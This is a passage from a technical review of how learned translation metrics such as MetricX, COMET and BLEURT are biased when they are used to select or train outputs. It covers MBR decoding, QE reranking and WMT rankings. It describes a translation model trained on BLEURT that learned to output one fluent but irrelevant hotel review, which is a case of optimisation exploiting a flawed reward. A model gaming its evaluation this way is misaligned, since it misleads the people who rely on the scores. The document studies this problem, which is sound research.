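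Larger versions of MetricX-24 were no less biased. For translation out of English, the share rose from 51.6% for the smallest version to 54.7% for the largest. In a related test, MetricX-24's score fell when the team added correct sentences to a passage one by one. They attribute this to training data with too few long, error-free examples, a shortage that also affects a larger model trained on the same data. Giving the metric a reference weakened the effect but did not remove it, so MBR decoding may suffer less from it than QE reranking.

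### A hotel review that scores well against any reference

Training a translation model to maximise a metric can expose much stranger errors. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training. Their model generated 12 candidate translations for each source sentence, a metric scored them against the human reference, and an update made the high-scoring ones more probable.

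Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT this way raised its BLEURT score by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET became negative. The model had learned to output a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the staff. Two versions of the review, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test-set translations. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a sentence about sunshine.

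Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT scores these sentences highly because it was trained on related data. BARTScore, a metric that uses a language model's probabilities, had a similar weakness, and a model trained on it kept repeating "Mallorca!" Training on COMET didn't cause a collapse, but the team points out that the metrics used to check for one could share a defect. When they trained on BLEURT and COMET together, the repeated sentences disappeared.

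Averaging over pseudo-references doesn't stop MBR decoding from selecting such a sentence, but the translation model would almost never sample a hotel review for a news sentence. Training can change what the model samples, and here it took 5,750 updates for the BLEURT score to peak. In the 2021 experiments by Freitag and colleagues, professional raters preferred translations selected with BLEURT in this language direction. The hotel review therefore shows that BLEURT can make severe errors, but not that those errors will affect MBR decoding.

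### The item that was out of stock

Kovacs and colleagues give an example in which MBR decoding selected a translation with an ordinary-looking error. The Chinese source says that, according to the seller, something hasn't happened yet and the item can ship in the afternoon. The previous sentence asks whether the item has shipped. MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL selected the same fluent translation, which wrongly says that the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. The table compares this translation with three other outputs, all scored against the human reference. Lower is better for MQM and MetricX, and higher is better for the rest.

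| Selected by | What has not happened yet | MQM | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Not stated | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MetricX and XCOMET-XXL | Item in stock | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| MetricX-QE | Item shipped | 0 | 0.438 | 0.997 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | Item ready | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

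CometKiwi23-XXL scored the wrong translation clearly below the greedy output. COMET-22 also scored it lower, but gave the same 0.68 to a translation in which the rater found no errors.

This example is weak support for Kovacs and colleagues' suggestion that a metric that doesn't use the source, such as MetricX, favours invented content shared by many pseudo-references, though the suggestion may hold in general. MetricX also gave the wrong translation its best score against the human reference, and mistakes in the pseudo-references can't affect that score. Also, only one of the eight different translations they show for this sentence mentions stock.

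The explanation fits XCOMET-XXL even less well, since that metric can use the source. It may still rely mainly on the reference, but a simpler explanation seems to be that it scored all the translations as nearly perfect, between 0.997 and 1.000, so a tiny difference decided the winner. MetricX also separated the wrong translation from a correct one by only 0.005. The wrong translation could be selected because both metrics failed to penalise the invented claim, even if neither rewarded it.

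Missing context may have contributed. The human raters could see the surrounding text, while the system translated each sentence separately, and this sentence alone does not make clear what hasn't happened yet. A single rating can also be unreliable. The rater found no error in "it was not ready yet" but marked a major accuracy error in another output containing "it is not yet ready".

### Tests of newer metrics

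The COMET versions that missed wrong numbers are from 2020 and 2021, and the metrics in the out-of-stock example are from 2023. Two studies from 2026 tested newer metrics by deliberately inserting errors.

Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, made 1,031 pairs of translations that differ by a single error. MetricX-24 did best overall and heavily penalised a changed pronoun, such as "I" for "he". No metric reliably detected a wrong tense or a changed title, such as "king" for "duke". However, the team standardised each metric's score changes, so if they subtracted the mean, as is usual, a value near zero indicates an average penalty instead of none. The relative size of the penalty still matters for decoding, because decoding can select a translation whose error is only lightly penalised.

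MetricX-24 penalised these errors about equally with and without the source. The standardised penalty for a changed pronoun was 1.13 with the source and 1.15 without it, and the penalty for a changed title was close to zero in both cases. This is further evidence that access to the source does not by itself solve the problem, although Classical Chinese is a hard case because the metrics' training data did not include it.

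Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, corrupted the reference instead, which is closer to what happens when a pseudo-reference is wrong. They kept the translation fixed and checked whether its score fell. XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL nearly always reacted to an added or removed negation. But when the reference contained a wrong name, the score rose in 27% of cases for XCOMET-XXL and 23% for MetricX-24-XXL. When the fewest names were swapped, the shares were 38% and 30%.

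Those percentages need some caution because there may be a problem with how the team built the name examples. In the same test, swapping names raised chrF by 43 points on average, when a wrong name should normally reduce the overlap. Both large metrics still lowered their scores for a wrong name on average, so they detect many of these errors. Neither study tested numbers as a separate category, so it is unclear how far newer metrics have fixed the weakness that was most pronounced in COMET.

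## How other metrics score the selected outputs

Counting wrong numbers or names reveals one weakness of a metric at a time. Scoring the selected outputs with metrics that were not used to select them is a broader check. In three large comparisons, the utility metric's score usually rose the most, other learned metrics mostly rose by less, and measures of word overlap often fell. It is harder to tell from these scores whether the translations got worse.

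### Fourteen metrics on fourteen language pairs

Kovacs and colleagues ran the widest comparison, using Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, to translate sentences in 14 language pairs. Ten were from English into languages such as Swahili, Tamil and Hungarian, and the other four were between English and German or Chinese. The team drew 128 samples per sentence with epsilon sampling, which excludes very improbable tokens. They then selected an output with each of 14 general-purpose metrics, using reranking for the QE metrics and MBR decoding for the others, and scored every selection with all 14. The table gives averages over the language pairs for some of the metrics. Lower is better in the MetricX column because MetricX predicts errors.

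| Selected by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
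| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

When MetricX was the utility metric, its own error score fell by 58%. XCOMET-XXL rose by 3.2 points, less than half of the 7.6 points it gained when it was the utility metric. COMET-22 and BLEURT fell slightly, while chrF lost 6.9 points and BLEU dropped from 26.4 to 18.1. All these differences are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but significance does not show which metric is right.

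Every metric gave its best score to the outputs selected with it. This is true by definition for QE metrics, but it is not guaranteed for MBR decoding, because the evaluation uses a human reference instead of pseudo-references.

Metrics also rated the selections of related metrics highly. MetricX rated MetricX-QE's selections well above CometKiwi23-XXL's (0.899 to 1.43, where lower is better). XCOMET-XXL, which comes from the same developers as CometKiwi, rated CometKiwi23-XXL's selections above MetricX-QE's (86.6 to 84.4, where higher is better). At most one of these rankings can be right about overall quality, so at least one metric must be responding to something else. This disagreement is better evidence of bias than the high scores alone, which could mean that related metrics recognise the same real improvements.

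The rewording that lowered chrF may also have caused the small drops in COMET-22 and BLEURT, whether or not it made the translations worse. These two metrics depend more than other learned metrics on wording close to the reference. When Pombal and colleagues compared different Chinese translations of the same English sentence, the correlation with chrF was 0.67 for COMET-22, 0.66 for BLEURT, 0.51 for a version of MetricX, 0.45 for XCOMET-XL and 0.35 for CometKiwi-22. In the table above, COMET-22 scored chrF's selections highest after its own.

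### Where COMET rises and chrF falls

Pombal and colleagues studied the same problem with Tower-v2-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and 20 candidates per sentence. They call it metric interference, meaning that the same metric, or a related one, both shapes the outputs and evaluates them. It was most pronounced for English to Chinese:

| Selected by | COMET-22 | BLEURT | MetricX-XL | XCOMET-XL | chrF | BLEU |
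|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 87.27 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 87.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 87.61 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 86.76 | 43.45 | 43.97 |
| BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 | 86.82 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

COMET-22 and BLEURT each scored the other's selections slightly below greedy decoding, while MetricX and XCOMET scored both sets above it. The disagreement between COMET-22 and BLEURT may be partly due to the small number of candidates. With 50 candidates, BLEURT scored COMET-22's selections level with greedy decoding, and COMET-22 scored BLEURT's slightly above it. The two metrics also agreed on the other three language pairs, even with 20 candidates.

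The fall in chrF was more persistent. When COMET-22 selected the outputs, chrF still fell by 2.9 points with 50 candidates, and by 3.6 points with a 70-billion-parameter version of the model and 20 candidates. The drop varied by language, however, and was only 1.25 points for English to German.

Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when one system outscores another by more than one COMET point, people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. They consider that figure too high when COMET was used to select the outputs, because metric interference distorts COMET's scores.

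Comparing the changes in COMET-22 and chrF sentence by sentence helps explain the averages. The control comparison was between the greedy outputs of the 70-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, since no metric had selected either set. COMET-22 and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of those sentences. When the smaller model's greedy outputs were replaced with its COMET-22 selections, the share was about 63%, and for roughly another third of sentences COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET-22 tended to rise by almost two points.

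COMET-22 could rise in this way because selection exploits its errors, or because the selected translations are better in ways that chrF cannot detect, such as being clearer with the same amount of overlap with the reference. The control does not separate these explanations. The two models' greedy outputs differ by only 0.1 COMET points on average, so the comparison is little guide to what a real improvement of one point would look like.

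Selecting with BLEURT instead also raised COMET-22 relative to chrF, but by less. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the high correlation (0.75) between the two learned metrics. They conclude that a related metric may be less biased than the utility metric but is still biased.

### Training data and language-model judges

A metric can also influence outputs less directly, when it is used to select a model's training data. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, on sets of 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They selected one set with each of the reference-free versions of CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, and drew another at random. Any two of the metric-selected sets had at most about 3% of their combined examples in common.

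For English to Chinese, the highest score on each of the three metrics went to the model trained on data selected by that metric. But overlap with human translations usually improved as well. Training on CometKiwi's selection raised chrF by 2.2 points and BLEU by 4.5 compared with training on random data, whereas MBR decoding with learned metrics lowered both compared with greedy decoding. On the other three language pairs, there was little sign of this pattern of metrics favouring the data they selected. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection had the best score on every metric with one exception, and it scored higher on XCOMET than the model trained on XCOMET's selection.

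Filtering probably made one English to German model worse, even though its score rose on the metric used for filtering. Training on data filtered with XCOMET, rather than on random data, raised the XCOMET score from 62.3 to 64.9 but lowered COMET-22 from 69.3 to 65.5, CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2 and chrF from 50.8 to 39.6. BLEURT and the version of MetricX that uses a reference hardly changed. Harmless rewording is unlikely to explain such large drops in a lexical metric, a QE metric and a learned metric with a reference.

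Language models that grade translations have the same problem as other learned metrics. Pombal and colleagues tested two, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese to English. Higher is better in every column:

| Selected by | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| COMET-22 | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
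| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

Each judge gave its own selections by far the highest score and scored the other judge's selections above the greedy outputs. COMET-22 scored both judges' selections below the greedy outputs, although both judges scored COMET-22's selections above them. A language-model judge can therefore rate outputs as better than greedy decoding when an established metric rates them as worse, and we can't tell from these scores which is right.

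### Do the other metrics lose what COMET gains?

Soetedjo and colleagues argue that MBR decoding inflates scores on the utility metric by directly sacrificing scores on other metrics, and they developed a correction called SVD-MBR. Their results support a weaker claim. For English to German, they used M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, and compared MBR decoding with outputs drawn from the same sampler without metric-based selection. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, using COMET as the utility raised COMET by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5.

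These numbers are hard to compare because a BLEU point and a COMET point measure different things. The team also selected outputs separately for each metric to find its ceiling, the best score that the 256 candidates allowed. The table below uses these ceilings to put the metrics on a common scale, where 100% would mean that a metric rose from the baseline to its ceiling.

| Metric | Change with COMET selecting | Share of possible gain | Change with BLEURT selecting | Share of possible gain |
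|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +8.0 | 75% | +2.0 | 19% |
| CometKiwi | +4.9 | 56% | +1.2 | 14% |
| BLEURT | +3.3 | 24% | +7.4 | 53% |
| BERTScore | +0.9 | 13% | +0.9 | 12% |
| chrF | +0.5 | 4% | −0.1 | −1% |
| BLEU | −0.5 | −3% | −1.4 | −7% |

When outputs were selected with COMET, the COMET score rose by three quarters of its possible gain and the BLEURT score by about a quarter of its own. The gains are clearly disproportionate, but four of the five metrics not used for selection rose, and the fall in BLEU was small compared with the range available. CometKiwi's large gain may partly reflect its similarity to COMET. BERTScore compares words using a pretrained network's representations and is not trained on human ratings, so its smaller gain is somewhat more independent evidence of improvement.

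Soetedjo and colleagues also averaged the off-target metrics after standardising their scores across decoding methods. The baseline's average was 0.02. The other averages depended on the number of pseudo-references:

| Utility metric | 4 pseudo-references | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.71 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| chrF | −0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| BLEURT | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| COMET | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
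| BERTScore | −0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

With 256 pseudo-references, the off-target average was above the baseline for all five utility metrics. With four, it was below the baseline for every utility except COMET, but the utility metric's own score did not always improve either. Selecting with BLEU, for example, lowered BLEU by 1.7 points. This looks like the effect of sampling noise, which makes selection worse by any measure, rather than of selection raising one metric while lowering the others.

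Going from 4 to 256 pseudo-references raised all six metrics under all five utilities. With COMET as the utility, its gain over the baseline grew from 7.2 to 8.0 points, and the off-target average also rose. These averages depend on which methods are in the comparison, so only differences within one comparison are informative. The same COMET selections score 0.88 in one comparison and 0.65 in another.

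They also argue that a larger search gives decoding more opportunities to exploit the metric's flaws. This is plausible, and it happens in the simple model with an overrated error. But their experiment kept the number of candidates at 256 and varied only the pseudo-references, so it did not test this. Pombal and colleagues did enlarge the pool, from 20 to 50 candidates. For English to Chinese, selecting with COMET-22 then raised COMET-22 by 1.5 points instead of 1.2, lowered chrF by 2.9 instead of 3.5, and raised XCOMET by 1.1 instead of 0.7. All three scores were therefore better with the larger pool, though 50 candidates may be too few for the harm to appear.

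A variant of MBR decoding that weights the pseudo-references by the model's probabilities gave similar results. COMET again gained 8.0 points, while BLEU lost 0.8. In news summarisation, selecting with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, raised ROUGE-1 by 3.0 points and BERTScore by 0.7. Selecting with BERTScore lowered ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, by only 0.1.

In some translation experiments, the off-target average fell even with 256 pseudo-references. With standard MBR decoding, this happened only for German to English with BLEU as the utility, where BLEU rose by 0.3 points and the average dropped from 0.31 to 0.09. Four of the five other metrics fell, but none by more than half a point. The largest falls came with a faster variant that estimates some of the comparisons instead of computing them all. For English to German, it lowered the average by 0.44 with BLEU as the utility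 and by 0.59 with chrF, although chrF's own score also fell. With COMET or BLEURT as the utility, the average rose in both language directions and with every variant, so these falls are not evidence that learned metrics cause general harm.

### What a second metric can establish

The normal model used earlier for random error helps to separate what these comparisons can and cannot establish. Suppose that the utility metric has a correlation of *r* with quality across the candidates and that an off-target metric has a correlation of *t*. Let *c* be the correlation between the two metrics' errors, the parts of their scores that quality does not explain. The correlation between the scores is then

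$$\rho = rt + c\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-t^2)}$$

If *m*<sub>N</sub> is the expected highest utility score among *N* candidates, choosing the highest-scoring candidate raises quality by *r* times *m*<sub>N</sub> and changes the off-target score by *ρ* times *m*<sub>N</sub>. The table gives both changes in standard deviations for 100 candidates and *t* = 0.5.

| *r* | *c* | Change in off-target score | Change in quality |
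|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.31 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.63 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.57 | +1.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +1.09 | 0 |

If the metrics' errors are independent, the off-target score rises by less than quality does. Even an unbiased metric with random errors would therefore produce an off-target gain smaller than the utility metric's gain. This gap confirms that the utility score overstates the improvement, but it does not imply any harm to quality.

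If the two metrics' errors are negatively correlated, the off-target score can fall while quality improves. This could happen when a learned metric overrates free wording and BLEU penalises it. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that lexical metrics may be biased against the metric used for selection, and they leave separating bias from real differences to future work. In 2021, BLEU also fell on the translations that raters preferred. A drop is therefore a reason to inspect the translations for problems such as omissions or wrong names, but not enough to conclude that they are worse.

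If the two metrics' errors are positively correlated, the second metric can be badly misleading. In the last row of the table, the utility metric is unrelated to quality, yet selecting with it raises the off-target score by more than one standard deviation. Real learned metrics probably share a considerable part of their errors. If the errors of COMET-22 and BLEURT were independent, each metric would need a correlation of about 0.87 with quality to explain their correlation of 0.75 with each other. In the COMET-22 paper, measured agreement with human ratings was only 0.437 for COMET-22 and 0.370 for BLEURT. Those figures come from different data, and noise in the human ratings lowers them, but these factors are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

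The model predicts changes relative to an average candidate, while Pombal and colleagues compared the selections with greedy decoding. COMET-22 and chrF had a correlation of 0.67 across translations of the same sentence, so the model predicts that selecting with COMET-22 would raise chrF. chrF instead fell relative to greedy decoding, perhaps because greedy outputs have more conventional wording than most samples, or because the two metrics agree less among the candidates that COMET-22 scores highest.

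Adding more automatic metrics would not remove the uncertainty, because their scores give an estimate of *ρ*, and many combinations of *r*, *t* and *c* fit the same *ρ*. To estimate *r*, researchers need human ratings of translation quality.

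## How human judges rate the selected outputs

In a human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, translations chosen with a single learned metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding and sometimes clearly worse, even where other learned metrics had scored them as better. Human rankings at the WMT conference also show that metrics overrate some systems that use MBR decoding, although the human judges placed other such systems at or near the top.

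### Ratings in six language pairs

The raters judged Gemini 1.0 Pro translations from English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and from Chinese into English. Kovacs and colleagues took 400 source passages for each language pair. The same rater marked the MQM errors in every version of a passage, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one method. The table gives average error scores (lower is better), and an asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding. "Regional COMET" is AfriCOMET for Swahili and Hausa and IndicCOMET for Hindi and Malayalam.

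| Language pair | Human translation | Greedy decoding | MetricX | MetricX-QE | Regional COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.52 | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 | – |
| Chinese to English | 2.42 | 2.56 | 3.15* | 3.05 | – |
| English to Swahili | 1.41 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| English to Hausa | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| English to Hindi | 1.50* | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
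| English to Malayalam | 1.94 | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60* | 2.29* |
| All six | 1.80* | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.77* | – |

The paper names four cases in which using a single metric did significantly worse than greedy decoding. Three are in the table: MetricX for Chinese to English, and MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET for English to Malayalam. The fourth is AfriCOMET-QE for English to Swahili, which scored 1.44. The paper's own results table marks two more, XCOMET-XXL for Chinese to English (3.04) and CometKiwi23-XXL for English to German (2.96).

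Across all metrics and language pairs, outputs selected with a single metric were compared with greedy decoding 24 times. They scored worse in 18 comparisons, six of them significantly, and better in the other six, none significantly. If the choice of method made no difference, about one of the 24 comparisons would look significant by chance, so the six significant losses are unlikely to be an accident.

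On average across the 14 language pairs of the automatic evaluation, six other learned metrics scored MetricX-QE's selections above greedy decoding, but human raters judged them significantly worse than greedy decoding across the six pairs they rated. COMET-22, BLEURT, chrF and BLEU agreed with the human raters, but perhaps only because all four tend to penalise wording that departs from the reference.

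### More accuracy errors

MQM also shows which kinds of error changed. Accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, change the meaning, while fluency errors are faults in the target language. The remaining errors here concern style, terminology and local conventions.

| Output | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs, greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| All six pairs, MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
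| All six pairs, MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Chinese to English, greedy decoding | 1.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Chinese to English, MetricX | 2.57 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Chinese to English, MetricX-QE | 2.54 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

For Chinese to English, choosing outputs with MetricX reduced the fluency penalty by a third but raised the accuracy penalty by about half. The translations became worse overall because accuracy errors carried a much larger penalty to begin with. Accuracy errors rose in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

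Fluency improved less consistently. All five metrics tested on Chinese to English reduced fluency errors, but for the four African and Indian languages, fluency improved in only one of 14 comparisons. The Chinese to English translations generally became more fluent but less accurate, while translations into Malayalam, for instance, became worse in both respects. The significance marks for separate error types seem to repeat those for the totals, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences are reliable.

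### Why earlier studies found improvements

These results conflict with several earlier human evaluations, including the 2021 experiments with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding has less to offer now because translation models have improved. In their view, it used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, but modern language models are fluent without it, so the accuracy errors that selection introduces would outweigh the remaining benefit.

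Their main evidence is that greedy decoding now compares well with human translators. In 2021, the human translation into German had about a fifth of the error score of beam search. In the newer study, greedy decoding scored better than the human translation in five of the six language pairs. The team writes that it did so in all six, but in their table the human translation scores better for Chinese to English. The comparison also depends on the quality of the human translations, which the team acknowledges may have been poor.

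Other evidence fits the explanation less well. An ensemble of metrics chose significantly better translations from the same samples, so improvement was still possible. If a weak baseline left more room for improvement, MetricX should have helped most where greedy decoding made the most errors. Instead, MetricX did best on Hindi, where greedy decoding had its lowest error score, and worst on Chinese to English, where greedy decoding had its highest. However, different raters worked on different languages, so those scores are only roughly comparable.

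The 2021 study contains two counterexamples. MBR decoding with BLEURT reduced major omissions, which are accuracy errors, so it improved more than fluency. It also lowered the human ratings for the weaker of the two translation models, although that model should have benefited more.

A narrower version of the explanation seems more plausible. When a model improves, its candidates may become more similar in quality while the metric's errors stay just as large. The metric would then rank the candidates less reliably, and the chosen output could be worse than that of greedy decoding, as in the normal model with a weak metric.

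The choice of metric could also matter, because raters in the newer study did not judge translations selected with BLEURT. Instead, Kovacs and colleagues used each metric to rank the outputs that raters had judged, with the 128 samples as pseudo-references, as in MBR decoding. They then calculated how closely each ranking agreed with the ratings, and concluded that an untested metric would probably not have done much better.

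This conclusion is uncertain for BLEURT, which agreed with the raters more than MetricX did in three of the six language pairs. For English to German, BLEURT's agreement was 0.134 and MetricX's was 0.089, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both figures are low, and they cover only human translations and outputs that a decoding method had already selected. BLEURT could therefore still help in the language direction where it helped in 2021.

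Noise in the ratings may also explain the conflict. For English to German, translations chosen with XCOMET-XXL scored 0.52 points worse than greedy decoding, but the difference was not significant. The improvements with BLEURT in 2021 were smaller, at 0.37 and 0.46 points, so the newer study could easily have missed a similar improvement in one language pair. It was less likely to miss one across all six pairs, where a 0.25-point loss with MetricX-QE was significant. The lack of a general improvement with MetricX is therefore better established than the result for any one pair.

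### Whether unfamiliar text was to blame

Learned metrics may work worse on text unlike their training data. The German and Chinese test sets included speech transcripts and posts from the social network Mastodon, which are rare in the data used to train MetricX and XCOMET-XXL. Kovacs and colleagues therefore compared the results by type of text. These are the error scores for English to German, again with an asterisk for a significant difference from greedy decoding:

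| Type of text | Greedy decoding | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.52 |
| User reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| Mastodon posts | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Speech transcripts | 3.59 | 3.37 | 5.43* |

MetricX did worse than greedy decoding only on news, which should have been the most familiar type. XCOMET-XXL's selections were much worse on speech, as expected. For Chinese to English, MetricX did worse on all three types of text, but the losses were significant only on user reviews and manuals. The team found no clear effect of text type and doubts that it is the main cause. But each type makes up only part of the 400 passages, so this check could detect only large effects.

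All of the rated translations came from one model, with one sampling method and 128 samples per passage. Each passage had only one rater, so the ratings don't show how often a second rater would have disagreed. The study shows that learned metrics can overrate their own and each other's selections, but not how often MBR decoding fails with other models.

### Tower-v2 at WMT24

WMT's general translation task compares complete systems, first with automatic metrics and then with human ratings. In 2024, Unbabel entered a 70-billion-parameter version of its Tower-v2 model that used MBR decoding with COMET. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2024) that this system came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. In the human ranking, it was in the winning group for eight of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for nine.

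The organisers think the system's position was probably inflated because the automatic ranking used the same metric, COMET, as the system used for decoding. Pombal and colleagues specify that the ranking combined MetricX-XL with CometKiwi-XL, a quality estimation (QE) metric from the COMET family. The inflated position is therefore an example of bias shared between related metrics.

Tower-v2 still did very well in the human evaluation and won more language pairs than any other participating team's system. The human results show that its automatic ranking was inflated, but they do not show a loss of quality. They also cannot show whether MBR decoding helped, because the organisers had no version of Tower-v2 without it for comparison.

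Pombal and colleagues used the WMT24 ratings to compare Tower-v2 with four systems that had not used COMET. For each English-to-Chinese translation, they measured the difference in COMET score and in human score. As a control, they repeated this with GPT-4, the system that human judges rated best for this language pair. For Tower-v2, COMET differences were inflated relative to human ones, much as they had been relative to chrF differences in the earlier comparison. However, GPT-4 and Tower-v2 differ in much more than decoding, so differences in training could explain part of the inflation.

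The team also tested whether a different metric would have ranked Tower-v2 more accurately. For each pair of systems, their measure compares the confidence that one is better based on the metric's scores with the confidence based on human ratings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The last column covers only comparisons with three strong competitors: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

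| Metric | Tower-v2 against all systems | Tower-v2 against the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

COMET-22 agreed with human ratings at least as well as the other learned metrics did, even though it was used for decoding. Switching to another learned metric would therefore not have solved the problem. All the learned metrics were less accurate for the strongest systems, where a reliable ranking matters most. chrF agreed with human ratings much less on average. It was more accurate than any of the four learned metrics for four of the 11 language pairs, including English to Japanese, but for English to Czech it scored 0.307 while they scored 0.998. The human ratings give little support for treating a fall in chrF as evidence of lower quality.

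### Which systems moved at WMT25

The following year, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might again favour systems that rerank candidates with QE or MBR decoding. To reduce this bias, they combined MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi with two language-model judges. They noted that developers may have optimised their systems for such judges too.

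The official results are in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For most language pairs, annotators marked errors and then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. Eleven of the 36 teams reported using MBR decoding. The table compares automatic and human positions for four systems, each in the language pair where it achieved its best human result:

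| System | MBR decoding reported | Language pair | Automatic position | Human position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | No | English to Korean | 1 | 1–3 |
| Algharb | Yes | English to Chinese | 2 or lower | 1 |
| CommandA-WMT | Yes | English to Czech | 3 | 5–6 |
| Command A | No | English to Egyptian Arabic | 15 | 3 |

The metrics most prominently overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers did not report using MBR decoding. It ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, but human evaluation placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Its developers trained it on preferences between translations. If metrics supplied those preferences, training could have inflated its scores as MBR decoding can, but the findings do not establish the cause.

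CommandA-WMT fell two or three places in Czech. This is weak evidence by itself, because the human ranking includes a human translation, which can push a system down one place, and a single annotator did all the Czech ratings.

The Arabic results are more informative because they allow a comparison between CommandA-WMT and Command A, the general-purpose model behind it. The automatic ranking put CommandA-WMT fifth and Command A fifteenth, but the human ranking put Command A third and CommandA-WMT below it. CommandA-WMT scored higher than Command A on all three learned metrics (0.311 against 0.238 on XCOMET-XL, for example). GPT-4.1, one of the two language-model judges, scored Command A higher, at 80.0 against 75.4, in line with the human ranking.

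MBR decoding may have contributed to this reversal, but CommandA-WMT also had additional preference training. Dialect may be another factor, since the task required Egyptian Arabic and the learned metrics may not have penalised standard Arabic enough.

Laniqo, which used both MBR decoding and QE, is a similar case. For English to Czech, it had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score of any system, but both language-model judges scored it well below the leaders. Its best position in any human ranking was between 12th and 17th.

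The organisers also used the automatic scores to choose which systems people evaluated, because they could afford human evaluation for only about 18 per language pair. Any system left out kept its automatic rank as its official result. An inflated score could therefore get a system chosen for human evaluation in place of a better one.

### Favourable results with stronger models

Algharb is the best recent evidence that a system using MBR decoding can satisfy human judges. This 14-billion-parameter model, which uses both MBR decoding and QE, ranked first on its own for English to Chinese at WMT25. Wenyiil, another 14-billion-parameter system that uses both methods, shared the top three places for English to Ukrainian.

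A later human evaluation confirmed that Algharb was strong. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, asked professional translators to score ten of the WMT25 translations from English into Japanese, including a human one. The translators saw between one and four versions of each document at a time. These are the average scores out of 100 when they saw three:

| Translation | MBR decoding reported at WMT25 | Score |
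|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83.2 |
| Algharb | Yes | 82.6 |
| Human translation | – | 81.3 |
| Claude 4 | No | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 77.1 |
| Yolu | Yes | 70.8 |
| Laniqo | Yes | 64.5 |

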